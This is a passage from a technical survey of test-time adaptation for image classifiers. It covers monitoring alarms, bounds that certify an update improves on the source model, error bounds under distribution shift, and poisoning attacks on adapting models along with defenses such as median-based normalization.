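where $\epsilon_j$ sets the direction and size of the bet and can depend only on earlier inputs. A positive $\epsilon_j$ bets that entropy has risen. With $\epsilon_j=1$, a position of 0.9 multiplies the money by 1.4, while a position of 0.2 multiplies it by 0.7. If the entropy distribution hasn't changed, the chance of ever reaching 10 units is again at most 10%.

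POEM uses the same bets to choose a target entropy $\tilde Z_j$ for each input, closer to what the source distribution would produce. It then takes a gradient step to reduce

$$\tfrac12\big(H(p(x_j))-\tilde Z_j\big)^2.$$

Tent always lowers entropy, but entropy matching can raise or lower it, and should leave the model nearly unchanged when there is no shift. Bar and colleagues illustrate the difference with two overlapping classes and a classifier that is already optimal. Minimizing entropy moves the decision boundary until every input gets the same label, while entropy matching keeps the boundary near where it started. When they shift all the inputs by the same amount, entropy matching restores the lost accuracy, while entropy minimization again gives every input the same label.

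This protects against one cause of collapse, but Bar and colleagues' test detects changes in entropy, not in error. A hospital that sends more borderline patches will raise the average entropy even if the model handles them as well as it should. Matching the old distribution would then make the model overconfident. A model can also be confidently wrong without any change in its entropy distribution, and the test would not detect this.

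When adaptation succeeds, it also removes the evidence that the bettor relies on, because POEM trains the model to make its target entropies look like source entropies. If the bettor's money stops growing, the model may have recovered, or it may have learned to produce the usual level of confidence while still making mistakes. An operator would need a separate check to tell which.

### Adding a few target labels

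Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, drop the assumption about false flags by requiring a few true labels at every step. A second model, or the deployed model itself, supplies artificial labels for the other inputs. The true labels then correct the bias that the artificial ones introduce:

$$\hat R_t=\underbrace{\hat R^{\text{true}}_{\text{labeled}}}_{\text{true labels}}+\ \eta_t\Big(\underbrace{\hat R^{\text{artificial}}_{\text{unlabeled}}-\hat R^{\text{artificial}}_{\text{labeled}}}_{\text{artificial labels}}\Big).$$

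The weight $\eta_t$ depends only on earlier data. Suppose the artificial labels give an error rate of 20% on the unlabeled patches and 18% on the labeled ones, while the true labels give 28% on the labeled ones. With $\eta_t=1$, the estimate is $28+(20-18)=30\%$. The two artificial terms have the same expected value, so they cancel on average and the estimate is unbiased even if the artificial labels are poor. Good artificial labels reduce the estimate's variance, which tightens the bound and triggers the alarm sooner.

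In an experiment on CIFAR-10 images with increasing noise, each step supplied one labeled image and 15 unlabeled ones. The true risk passed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, using only the labeled images, raised one at about step 800. Schirmer and colleagues' label-free alarm never went off.

That comparison puts the label-free alarm at a disadvantage, because the monitored model did not adapt and the threshold therefore stayed fixed. But it confirms that the alarm can miss a real failure. Most of the improvement over the label-free alarm came from the true labels, since adding 15 unlabeled images per step triggered the alarm only about 40 steps earlier. In a similar test on a language model that answered questions, the risk passed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about step 500 with the artificial labels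 and step 530 without them. A better labeling model helped more, with the alarm coming at step 509 for a small open model and step 450 for GPT-4.1.

Zhang and colleagues leave the combination with test-time adaptation to future work. Labeling one patch in 16 may be too much for a hospital, but even at a lower rate, confident mistakes among the labeled patches would still count as mistakes. With true labels, the operator can also compute an upper confidence bound on the running risk. If that bound stays below the limit, the operator has evidence that the model still performs acceptably, which a silent alarm can't provide.

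## Proving that an update beats the source model

An upper bound on an adapted model's error can show that the model still works acceptably, but not that it improved on the source model. Even if the tissue model's error is at most 30% after adaptation, the source model's error on the same slides might have been 25%. To know that an update helped, the operator needs an upper bound below zero on its excess risk, which is the adapted model's error minus the source model's.

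### Comparing both models on the same inputs

A simple approach is to bound each model's risk separately and subtract. Ariq and colleagues show how much information this can waste, using an example that is easy to apply to tissue. Suppose the source model misclassifies 20% of sharp patches and 80% of blurred ones, while the adapted model misclassifies 10% and 70%. The adapted model's error rate is then 10 percentage points lower for every mix of sharp and blurred patches.

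If the operator doesn't know the mix of blurred and sharp patches, the adapted model's error could be as high as 70% and the source model's as low as 20%. Subtracting these gives an upper bound of +50 points on the change in error from adaptation. No single hospital could reach that bound, because the 70% figure requires every patch to be blurred and the 20% figure requires every patch to be sharp.

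Bounding the difference directly keeps both models at the same hospital. Let $g_s(x)$ be the adapted model's expected loss on input $x$ minus the source model's, if labels follow the source's label rule, and let $g_t(x)$ be the same difference under the target's label rule. Write $D_s$ and $D_t$ for the excess risk on source and target. Then

$$D_t=\underbrace{D_s}_{\text{source excess risk}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_t[g_s]-\mathbb{E}_s[g_s]}_{\text{changed inputs}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_t[g_t-g_s]}_{\text{changed labels}}.$$

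Estimating $D_s$ requires only labeled source data. Estimating the effect of changed inputs also requires unlabeled target inputs. The effect of changed labels is zero under covariate shift. Otherwise it cannot be estimated without target labels, as with the two hospitals that make opposite diagnoses, so the operator has to assume a bound on it or collect labels.

As before, only patches on which the models disagree matter, so a bound can ignore the rest. In one of Ariq and colleagues' tests, the labels changed only where the models agreed. The penalty for changed labels was 118 points when computed over all inputs, but 3.5 when computed only over those on which the models disagreed.

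### A two-state example

Ariq and colleagues' main example has only two possible inputs. In terms of tissue, suppose every patch is either dark or pale, and 98% of dark patches and 2% of pale ones contain tumor at both hospitals. Dark patches make up 20% of the total at the old hospital and 80% at the new one. The source model calls every patch healthy, and the update would make it call every patch tumor. (A model that used the color would have 2% error at both hospitals, but it isn't among the candidates here.)

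At the old hospital, the source model has 21.2% error and the updated model has 78.8%, so $D_s$ is +57.6 points. The update lowers the error by 96 points on dark patches and raises it by 96 points on pale ones. The share of dark patches is 60 percentage points higher at the new hospital, so the effect of changed inputs is $0.6\times(-96)-0.6\times96=-115.2$ points. The target excess risk is therefore $57.6-115.2=-57.6$ points, which means the update lowers the error at the new hospital despite raising it at the old one.

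To prove this from samples, Ariq and colleagues first bound $D_s$ with a PAC-Bayes bound. Such a bound covers a weighted mixture of models, where each prediction comes from a model drawn at random according to the weights. The operator sets initial weights $\pi$ before seeing the data and may choose new weights $\rho$ afterwards. Rescale the excess risk to $q=(1+D_s)/2$, which lies between 0 and 1, and let $\hat q$ be its measured value on $n$ labeled source inputs. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every choice of $\rho$ satisfies

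$$\mathrm{kl}(\hat q\,\|\,q)\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)+\log(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here KL measures how far the new weights have moved from the initial weights $\pi$, and kl is the same measure applied to two probabilities. The bound loosens as the weights move further from $\pi$, to account for choosing them after seeing the data. With 10,000 labeled inputs and two equally weighted candidates, the right-hand side is about 0.001, and the upper bound on $D_s$ is 61.2 points, compared with a true value of 57.6.

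For the changed inputs, they use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between distributions. It relies on a kernel, which is a function that scores how similar two inputs are. The kernel gives functions of the input a norm, which in common cases is larger for functions that change sharply between similar inputs. The MMD is the largest difference in average value that a function of norm at most 1 can have between source and target:

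$$\mathrm{MMD}(P_s,P_t)=\sup_{\|g\|\le 1}\big(\mathbb{E}_t[g]-\mathbb{E}_s[g]\big).$$

If $g_s$ has norm $B$, the changed inputs can therefore raise the excess risk by at most $B\times\mathrm{MMD}$. In the example, the kernel treats two patches as similar only if they have the same color. The MMD is then the straight-line distance between the two sets of frequencies, $\sqrt{0.6^2+0.6^2}\approx0.85$, and $B$ is about 1.36. Their product is 115.2 points, so the bound allows the excess risk to rise by 115.2 points when it actually falls by that amount.

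Ariq and colleagues call the bound that adds this product "radial" because it depends only on how far the inputs have moved. Their "directional" bound instead estimates the signed difference $\mathbb{E}_t[g_s]-\mathbb{E}_s[g_s]$ and adds a margin for sampling error. The table shows average results in percentage points.

| | Radial bound | Directional bound |
|---|---|---|
| Source excess risk, upper bound | +61.2 | +61.2 |
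| Effect of changed inputs, upper bound | +120.5 | −109.9 |
| Effect of changed labels, assumed | 0 | 0 |
| Upper bound on target excess risk | +181.7 | −48.6 |
| True target excess risk | −57.6 | −57.6 |

Acceptance required a bound of −30 points or lower, so the update passed under the directional bound but not under the radial one. More data wouldn't help the radial bound, because that bound has to hold for every target within the given distance, including the source distribution, where the update does harm.

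### How often useful updates pass

Ariq and colleagues repeated each two-state test 1,000 times and each eight-state test 100 times, with samples of 10,000.

| Test | True excess risk (points) | Accepted with radial bound (%) | Accepted with directional bound (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two states, little or no shift | −17 to −21 | 100 | 100 |
| Two states, the example above | −57.6 | 0 | 100 |
| Two states, harmful update | +57.6 | 0 | 0 |
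| Eight states, large concentrated shift | −80.0 | 0 | 100 |
| Eight states, smaller concentrated shift | −40.1 | 0 | 100 |
| Eight states, moderate shift | −9.8 | 0 | 0 |

No harmful update passed, but the update that would have lowered error by 9.8 points didn't pass either. The directional bound also needs a lot of data. With samples of 500 instead of 10,000, the update in the example passed in only 3% of runs.

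The comparison methods suggest that some of this caution is unnecessary. If the label rule is known and unchanged, an operator can calculate each model's expected error directly on the target inputs, without an MMD. With samples of 500, this calculation led to acceptance in 84% of runs of the example. It also led to acceptance of the 9.8-point improvement every time, but in that case the margin covered only the sampling of target inputs, not errors in the estimated label rule.

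The bound was too cautious to be useful on real data. Ariq and colleagues used Covertype, a dataset that records forest type, elevation and other map features. They divided its inputs into 8 or 32 groups and moved the model from one geographic area to another. For one pair of areas, adapting without a check raised error in every run, by an average of 2.75 points. In an exploratory test with more candidate models, the largest average increase was 5.66 points.

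The certificate blocked all these harmful updates, but it also blocked every helpful one, so the result was the same as never adapting. Even the best available updates lowered error by less than a point on average, so there was little to gain. However, a direct comparison on 10,000 labeled target inputs accepted some helpful updates and no harmful ones.

No working certificate exists yet for neural image classifiers. The bounds require a function of known norm that stays close to $g_s$ on every possible input. If there are only a few states, we can check them all, but a close fit on sampled images doesn't guarantee a close fit on other images. Ariq and colleagues tried sorting a network's features into 32 clusters and treating each cluster as a state. This violates the theorem's conditions because an adapted network can produce different outputs for two images in the same cluster.

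All 36 runs of Tent on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C ended in rejection under the attempted bound. On CIFAR-10-C's most severe Gaussian noise, Tent cut the error from 74.2% to 27.7%, yet the average bound on its excess risk was +88.6 points. Across all runs, the allowance for uncertainty about $g_s$ alone averaged 45.9 points. Ariq and colleagues present this as a diagnostic failure and don't claim to have certified a network. The public source files for their May 2026 preprint omit the code and raw results, so other researchers cannot yet fully check the numbers.

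Without a certificate, an operator might accept an update whenever it raises the model's confidence. *FORGE* (2026), a method for small vision models on microcontrollers, applies this rule after updating the normalization statistics. On CIFAR-10-C, the rule kept the update for 12 of 15 corruptions and rejected both updates that would have lowered accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet-C, the source model was overconfident in its mistakes, and adaptation made it more accurate but less confident. The rule therefore rejected every update and gave up an average accuracy gain of 11.0 points. It would be even less suitable for Tent, which raises confidence whether or not it improves accuracy.

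Updates that each pass a check on their own can still harm the model when combined. *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (2026) describes a case in which all 113 proposed updates passed a check that compared each one with the same starting model, but applying them together left the model worse than if it had never changed. Comparing each update with the model produced by the previous updates avoided this. An operator who uses certificates repeatedly also has to divide the allowed failure probability among them, as with repeated alarm checks.

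### Bounding a network's error with a critic

Bounds that work for deep networks do exist, but they cover one model's error instead of its excess risk. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, start from how much more often two classifiers disagree on the target than on the source:

$$\Delta(h,h')=\mathbb{P}_t\big(h(x)\ne h'(x)\big)-\mathbb{P}_s\big(h(x)\ne h'(x)\big).$$

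The model $h$ makes an error wherever it disagrees with the true labeling $y^*$, so its target error is exactly its source error plus $\Delta(h,y^*)$. The true labeling of the target is unknown, so Rosenfeld and Garg replace $y^*$ with a critic, a second classifier trained to agree with the model on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs. The critic is linear and takes the network's features or logits as input.

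They assume that the true labeling has no larger a discrepancy than the critic. With $n_s$ source and $n_t$ target inputs that the critic has not trained on, the target error is then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

$$\hat R_s(h)+\hat\Delta(h,h')+\sqrt{\frac{(n_s+4n_t)\log(1/\delta)}{2n_sn_t}},$$

where the hats mark measured values. Suppose a tissue model has 7% source error, and its critic disagrees with it on 3% of source patches and 25% of target patches. With 1,000 patches from each hospital and $\delta=1\%$, the bound is $7+22+10.7$, or about 40%.

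The assumption is plausible because the critic is chosen to make the model look wrong, whereas the true labels are not. But apart from sampling error, the assumption is equivalent to saying that the bound holds, as with the assumption behind Schirmer and colleagues' alarm. The assumption also fails for the hospitals with opposite diagnoses. Their slides have the same distribution, so every critic has a discrepancy of zero and the bound stays near the source error.

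Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image datasets, including Camelyon17, with several training methods, such as BN-Adapt. With a critic that used the features, the bound held in every case but differed from the true accuracy by an average of 28.1 points. With a critic that used the logits, it held in 98.9% of cases and the average difference fell to 15.0 points. ATC was closer, with an average difference of 6.7 points, but overestimated accuracy 70% of the time.

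These figures exclude models trained with domain-adversarial methods, which make source and target features hard to tell apart. This also makes it hard for a critic to agree with the model on source data and disagree with it on target data, even if the model is wrong. For these models, the logit version held only 75% of the time. An adaptation method that trained target features to match the source would raise the same concern.

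Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, tighten the bound by not rewarding the critic for disagreeing on target inputs that resemble source inputs. They assume that where the two distributions overlap, the model disagrees with the true labels no more often on the target than on the source. In their tests, the average difference between the bound and the true accuracy fell from 15.3 to 11.9 points, but the share of valid bounds also fell, from 98.9% to 93.4%. Since they set $\delta$ to 1%, the tighter bound failed more than six times as often as it should have.

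*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) identifies a flaw in how both methods train the critic. Gradient descent can't maximize the critic's disagreement directly, so both methods train it to minimize a smoother loss. With more than two classes, minimizing that loss may not maximize the discrepancy, even with unlimited data. For example, if an input is 80% as common in the source as in the target, the critic should disagree with the model on it, because that adds more target disagreement than source disagreement. But with ten classes, Rosenfeld and Garg's loss favors agreement whenever this ratio is above about 56%. The critic then underestimates the discrepancy, and the bound looks tighter than it should.

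Marchant and colleagues' replacement loss penalizes only the probability the critic gives to the model's class. It produced the largest discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 comparisons. They say the new loss is provably free of the flaw, but this may depend on how the critic's probabilities are converted into a prediction. At the same input, the new loss is lowest when the critic gives the model's class a probability of 44%, which can still be the highest among ten classes. In their experiments, bounds based on either loss failed more often than the guarantee allows when $\delta$ was small.

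None of these bounds can show that an update beat the source model. That would also require a lower bound on the source model's target error, and subtracting one bound from the other would bring back the waste described earlier.

### Labeling the disagreements

A few target labels can replace these assumptions. The most direct check is to label $u$ random target inputs and measure the average difference in loss, $\bar d$, between the adapted and source models. If the operator fixed $H$ candidate updates beforehand, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every candidate satisfies

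$$D_t\;\le\;\bar d+\sqrt{\frac{2\log(H/\delta)}{u}}.$$

Ariq and colleagues compare their own bound with this one, which requires no kernel, no source data and no assumption about how the labels changed. For one candidate and $\delta=5\%$, the margin is 5.5 points with 2,000 labels and 2.4 with 10,000. On CIFAR-10-C, a direct check of this kind approved most of Tent's useful updates and none of its harmful ones. It cut average error from 30.8% to 13.8%, compared with 13.4% for always adapting.

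Random labeling is wasteful when the models rarely disagree. If the two tissue models give different answers on 4% of new patches, a pathologist who labels 100 random patches will see about four disagreements, and the other labels won't help choose between the models.

If the pathologist instead labels 100 patches drawn at random from the disagreements, and the adapted model is right on 70 of them, the estimated excess risk is $0.04\times(30\%-70\%)=-1.6$ points. By Hoeffding's inequality, the adapted model is right on at least 57.8% of all disagreements with 95% confidence. If the models disagree on exactly 4% of patches, the update therefore lowers the error by at least 0.6 points. This holds for any kind of shift, including a change in diagnostic criteria, as long as the labeled patches represent current conditions and the operator fixed both models before seeing the labels. Labeling patches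 drawn at random from the whole set would take about 2,500 labels to include 100 disagreements.

Ariq and colleagues tested targeted labeling with models that disagreed on 1% of inputs. Using 2,000 labels only on those inputs cut the uncertainty about their label rates from ±58.1 points to ±3.2. Finding them required screening about 200,000 unlabeled inputs. The update lowered error by 0.9 points, but it still never passed the PAC-Bayes certificate because the bound's other margins were too large. It passed the direct comparison in every run with 20,000 random labels. Targeted labels are therefore more useful in a direct comparison than as an addition to the certificate.

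*When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to choose among models for each batch. Its method, PORTAL, fixes every candidate's predictions before requesting labels, so each label tests all the candidates at once. It stops requesting labels when the remaining ones couldn't change the choice or wouldn't be worth requesting. The number of labels needed grows roughly as $V/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in accuracy between the two best candidates and $V$ is the variance of the difference in their results. Only inputs on which those two candidates disagree contribute to $V$.

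On PACS, always using an alternative based on mirrored images lowered accuracy by 5.80 points. An earlier version of PORTAL labeled three images per batch and used the alternative only when it made fewer errors on them, which raised accuracy by 2.26 points. Excluding the labeled images, the gain was 1.79 points, compared with 0.94 for three randomly chosen labels. On VLCS, which combines photographs from several older datasets, selection reduced the loss from 11.26 points to 0.35.

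Most of the benefit can come from avoiding harmful updates. When PACS images arrived grouped by class, updating the normalization statistics and averaging over mirrored views gave 22.58% accuracy, compared with 50.88% for the unchanged model and 51.28% for PORTAL. On CIFAR-10-C, where the same update nearly always helped, PORTAL reached 79.26%, slightly below the 79.65% from always applying the update.

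PORTAL chooses the model with the best estimated accuracy but doesn't limit the chance that the choice is worse than the source model. It can also go wrong if the labeled inputs are unrepresentative. Suppose the better model's true advantage is $\Delta$, the choice of inputs biases the measured advantage by $b$, and each label adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. After $m$ labels, the expected loss from choosing the wrong model is

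$$\Delta\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt m\,(\Delta+b)}{\sigma}\right).$$

If $\Delta$ is 2 points, $b$ is −3 points and $\sigma$ is 20 points, the expected loss is 1.2 points after 25 labels and 1.7 after 400. The loss grows because the extra labels make the operator more certain of the wrong answer. To prove that an update helps, the operator should therefore sample disagreements at random instead of picking the most dramatic ones.

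### Guarantees for each class

Excess risk is an average, so an update can pass with a negative excess risk while making the model worse at detecting tumors. One way to protect each class is to have the model return a set of plausible labels and require that, for every class, the set contains the true label at least 90% of the time. Requiring 90% only across all patches isn't enough. If 5% of patches contain tumor, a classifier that always returns only "healthy" includes the true label for 95% of patches but misses every tumor.

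Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, study how many target labels this stronger guarantee requires. Each class $c$ has a score $s(x,c)$, which is lower when the label fits the input better, and the prediction set includes every class whose score is at most its threshold $q_c$. A rule that returns every class for every input is valid without any target labels, but its sets are useless. The question is therefore how many labels are needed to keep the sets small.

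Han and colleagues prove that a method without target labels can't always return sets of possible labels that are both reliable and small. Suppose large masses of abnormal cells are tumor at both of two hospitals, but small clusters are tumor only at the second. If the two hospitals' slides look the same, the method must return the same sets at both. To cover enough tumors at the second hospital, it may have to include "tumor" for many small clusters, which makes the sets larger than necessary at the first. The proof lets the relation between slides and labels change in any way. Covariate shift and label shift restrict that change, so the result doesn't rule out label-free methods with small sets in those cases.

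Their remedy is to collect $m_c$ labeled target examples of each class and use one of their scores as the threshold. To cover every class at rate $1-\alpha$ with confidence $1-\delta$, the procedure can set a finite threshold for a class only if

$$m_c\;\ge\;\frac{\log\big(\delta/(2K)\big)}{\log(1-\alpha)},$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. With fewer examples, the set must always include that class. For 90% coverage with 95% confidence, the tissue task needs 42 examples per class. If 5% of patches contain tumor, finding 42 tumors takes about 840 random labels, because nobody knows which patches contain tumor before labeling them. The 182 species in iWildCam would need 85 photographs each, or 15,470 in total.

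These minimums make a threshold finite, but it may still be much higher than necessary. To bring every threshold within $\varepsilon$ of its ideal value, the number of labels per class must grow in proportion to $\varepsilon^{-2}\log K$, so halving the error takes four times as many labels. Han and colleagues prove that no method that fixes the number of labels per class in advance can improve on this rate in the worst case. Their analysis also assumes that the scores don't change, but an update changes them, so thresholds from before the update lose their guarantee. The operator would have to recompute the scores with the updated model, using labeled examples that were not used in the update.

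## Malicious inputs and certificates against them

The checks described so far assume that nobody is trying to make adaptation fail. But an adapting model learns from whatever its users submit, so a malicious user can change the answers that other people receive. When a model's weights are fixed, an altered input can still cause a wrong prediction, but only for that input.

### From one user's input to another's prediction

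A malicious input can affect how a model processes the other inputs in its batch. Suppose the feature from the paler-stain example, where batch normalization turned a patch's value of 1.5 into 1, responds to tumor. If an attacker replaces ten of the other patches in a batch of 200 with patches where the feature equals 3, the batch mean rises from 1 to 1.1 and the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.65. Normalization now turns the original patch's 1.5 into 0.61, which is weaker evidence of tumor, although nobody has altered that patch. This change is modest, but a network can have dozens of normalization layers, and the changes can build up across them.

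The other route is through the weights, since an update that the model keeps can also harm users whose inputs arrive much later.

Methods that adapt to one input at a time and then restore the source model, such as MEMO and standard Test-Time Training, block both routes, but most methods in this report leave at least one open.

### What the attacker knows

The danger depends heavily on what the attacker can see and how many inputs they control. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker, such as a malicious insider, who knows the model's current weights and can read the other inputs in the batch. The attacker in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023) can only submit inputs, but knows which adaptation method is running and has data similar to the model's training data.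 *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that the earlier assumptions were unrealistic and proposes a third set.

| | Wu and colleagues | Cong and colleagues | Su and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the model's weights | Yes, the current ones | No | Only the initial ones |
| Sees other users' inputs | Yes | No | No |
| Sees the model's answers to the attacker's own inputs | Yes | No | Yes |
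| Malicious share | 0.5–64% of a batch | All inputs during the main attack, various shares in mixed streams | 50% of the stream |
| Measure of harm | One chosen prediction, or error on the rest of the batch | Accuracy on 1,000 separate images | Error on other users' inputs |

No column is the most realistic in every respect. An attacker would rarely supply half of all inputs to a busy service, but a small service might get half of its inputs from a single account.

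### One chosen prediction

Wu and colleagues tested whether an attacker could make the model assign a chosen wrong label to a chosen image without altering that image. They used batches of 200 images at medium severity and six adaptation methods, including BN-Adapt and Tent. The table gives the range of success rates, in percent, across the six methods. A dash marks a share that this comparison did not include.

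| Test set | 2.5% malicious | 5% malicious | 10% malicious | 20% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | — | 23–26 | 46–55 | 83–93 |
| CIFAR-100-C | — | 26–47 | 72–94 | 99.9–100 |
| ImageNet-C | 58–81 | 93–99 | 100 | — |

Attacks using ten malicious images in a batch almost always succeeded on ImageNet-C but succeeded only about a quarter of the time on CIFAR-10-C, so a single success rate for "5% malicious inputs" would be misleading.

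BN-Adapt was usually the easiest target because the attack worked through the batch statistics alone. The other five methods also update their weights, but this gave little protection. The attack was less successful on VGG-19, which has 16 normalization layers, than on ResNet-26, which has 28. With 20% malicious images on CIFAR-10-C, it succeeded against BN-Adapt 79% of the time on VGG-19 and 93% of the time on ResNet-26. This difference is consistent with changes building up across layers, but the networks also differ in other ways.

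An attacker can also try to damage all the other predictions in the batch. With 10% malicious images on ImageNet-C, Tent's error on the remaining images rose from 45.5% to 75.0%. An operator who checks some labels would probably notice that, but a targeted attack can be much harder to notice. In one CIFAR-10-C test, Wu and colleagues kept the accuracy loss on other images to about 2 points while the targeted attack succeeded more than 75% of the time. An alarm with a 5-point tolerance would correctly not go off, since average risk had barely changed, even when the attacker's target was misclassified.

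Inspecting the inputs may not help either, because malicious changes to an image can be almost imperceptible. When Wu and colleagues limited each pixel change to 8 of 255 brightness levels, 32 malicious images in a batch of 200 were enough for an attack success rate of nearly 100% on ImageNet-C.

### Lasting damage and recovery

An attacker who sees none of this can still do harm. In the most striking result from Cong and colleagues, ten malicious inputs cut a model's accuracy from 76.20% to 41.83%. The model used DUA, a method that keeps a running average of the normalization statistics and updates it after each image. The paper's introduction attributes the result to Test-Time Training, but the Test-Time Training version of the same network started at only 65.20%.

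DUA's settings help explain why such a small number of inputs had an effect. Early images move the running average by almost 10% each, and later ones by as little as 0.5%. After the first ten images, only about 45% of the average still comes from the source model, so anyone who supplies those images controls more than half of the statistics.

Tent was harder to damage when malicious inputs were mixed with ordinary ones. When each input in 40 batches had a 20% chance of being malicious, Tent's accuracy fell by 2.9 points on clean CIFAR-10 images and 11.6 points on images with reduced contrast.

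The order of the inputs also matters. After 500 malicious images followed by 500 ordinary ones, DUA's accuracy on blurred images was 66.2%, above the unadapted model's 58.1%. With the order reversed, it was 44.4%. Each image replaces 0.5% of the running average, so 500 ordinary images leave only about 8% of the earlier statistics in it and largely undo the attack. Cong and colleagues acknowledge that this recovery limits their attack, though predictions made before it can already have done harm.

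Su and colleagues placed malicious batches between ordinary ones, so most of the damage had to come from what the model retained from them. They compared seven attacks, but only five on ImageNet-C. The table shows the error on other users' images without an attack and under the strongest attack, with the malicious batches spread evenly through the stream.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C: no attack → strongest attack (%) | CIFAR-100-C: no attack → strongest attack (%) | ImageNet-C: no attack → strongest attack (%) |
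|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.8 | 46.2 | 82.1 |
| Tent | 19.7 → 73.9 | 60.3 → 92.1 | 63.5 → 78.0 |
| EATA | 18.0 → 45.2 | 32.2 → 47.3 | Not reported |
| SAR | 18.9 → 26.8 | 31.6 → 56.1 | 61.3 → 72.6 |
| CoTTA | 16.5 → 18.3 | 32.1 → 32.8 | 63.0 → 68.8 |
| ROID | 16.4 → 19.1 | 29.1 → 32.3 | 53.4 → 59.9 |

Su and colleagues conclude that test-time adaptation is more robust than earlier work suggested. Their results support this for CoTTA and ROID, which performed much better than the unadapted model on all three test sets even though the attacker supplied half the inputs, but not for Tent, whose error on CIFAR-10-C nearly quadrupled. On ImageNet-C, every method in the table still beat the unadapted model under attack, so the attack reduced the benefit of adaptation without eliminating it.

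Keeping the current weights secret gave almost no protection. The attacker raised Tent's error on CIFAR-10-C to 73.9% by training an imitation of the deployed model on its answers, compared with 73.6% with direct access to the real weights.

The experiments also favor the attacker by allowing each pixel value to change by up to 30% of its full range, almost ten times the change that Wu and colleagues describe as nearly imperceptible. They measure only average error, so they don't show whether CoTTA and ROID would resist an attack on a single chosen image.

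### Replacing the mean with a median

A single malicious input can shift a batch mean by a large amount if its value is extreme enough. In *MedBN*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) replace the mean in each normalization layer with the median, which extreme values affect less. They prove that the median stays within the range of the benign values as long as fewer than half of the values are malicious. The change requires no new training and works with existing adaptation methods.

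Suppose nine benign patches have feature values 1 through 9, and a malicious tenth patch has a value of 1,005. The mean rises from 5 to 105, but the median rises only from 5 to 5.5.

The theorem covers only the center, but normalization also divides by a measure of spread. MedBN still computes the spread from an average, the mean squared distance from the median. In the example, the standard deviation rises from 2.6 to 316. Patches with values of 1 and 9 used to differ by 3.1 after normalization and now differ by 0.025, so the layer erases nearly all the information in the feature. Real images have a limited range of pixel values, so such an extreme feature is unlikely, but the proof doesn't rule out smaller distortions of this kind. Park and colleagues also tried a median-based measure of spread, which defended well but substantially lowered accuracy, so they kept the average.

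The MedBN paper tests the defense with seven adaptation methods on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C under four kinds of attack. It reports that MedBN was more robust than the alternatives in every case, with a negligible loss of accuracy when there was no attack. In the main threat model, the attacker knows the weights, the whole batch with its labels, and the defense. This makes the results more convincing, because many defenses fail once an attacker plans around them.

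MedBN protects the batch statistics but not the gradient step. If every input in a batch is malicious, as in the experiments by Su and colleagues, the attacker also controls its median, and the resulting weights can carry over to the next batch. A median therefore helps most when an attacker controls a minority of every batch.

### Other defenses

Wu and colleagues tried mixing the batch statistics with those of the source model, which users can't alter. On ImageNet-C, they could give the source statistics a weight of up to 60% before accuracy on corrupted images began to fall. This mixing, combined with a source model trained to resist altered images, lowered the attack's success rate to about 20% when 10% of the batch was malicious. They also used only the source statistics in the last few layers, where the attack had the largest effect. In the standard model, doing this in the last eight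 layers lowered the success rate by about 40 percentage points, with little loss of accuracy. Attackers could still overcome these defenses by adding more malicious inputs. Most of these tests used BN-Adapt, because the attack didn't exploit weight updates and testing other methods with it could have made them look safer than they were.

Training the source model on altered images also stopped the decline in Cong and colleagues' test, although their introduction describes all four of their defenses as ineffective. This defense lowered the model's ordinary accuracy and made each round of training take about 13 times as long. The other three defenses were reducing the images' color depth, randomly resizing them and compressing them, and none prevented the damage.

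Filters that skip uncertain predictions are unreliable on their own. Park and colleagues found that when 20% of each batch was malicious, malicious images still made up at least 15% of what passed the filters of ETA and SoTTA. Predictions on these images tended to have low entropy, and such filters are designed to keep confident predictions.

Combining several defenses worked better. Su and colleagues started with plain entropy minimization on CIFAR-10-C, added defenses one at a time, and measured error under two attacks, one using high-entropy inputs and the other low-entropy inputs.

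| Defenses in use | Error under high-entropy attack (%) | Error under low-entropy attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9 | 54.1 |
| Entropy threshold | 35.9 | 46.2 |
| Threshold and altered copies of each image | 20.1 | 24.0 |
| Threshold, altered copies and a slowly updated teacher | 19.8 | 20.2 |

The last row is close to Tent's 19.7% error without an attack. Randomly restoring weights helped when used alone but added nothing to the full combination. Su and colleagues designed the low-entropy attack to get past a threshold, but neither attack specifically targeted altered copies or a slow teacher. An attacker who planned for both defenses might do better. The comparison also omits each combination's error without an attack, so it doesn't show how the defenses affect error in normal use.

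SAFER, a defense from June 2026, also uses altered copies of each input, pooling the model's predictions over them. Pooling can help if a crop or flip disrupts a malicious pattern, but not if poisoned weights cause the same mistake on every copy.

### Certifying a single prediction

These defenses have only been shown to resist the attacks that researchers tried. A certificate from randomized smoothing also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, as long as they change the input by no more than a certified amount. The certified prediction is the class that the model chooses most often over many noisy copies of the input.

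Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, give the standard formula for the certified radius. Suppose the noise in each pixel value is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $\underline{p_+}$ be a lower bound on the probability of the winning class under this noise, and $\overline{p_-}$ an upper bound on the probability of any other class. The prediction then stays the same for every change to the input of length up to

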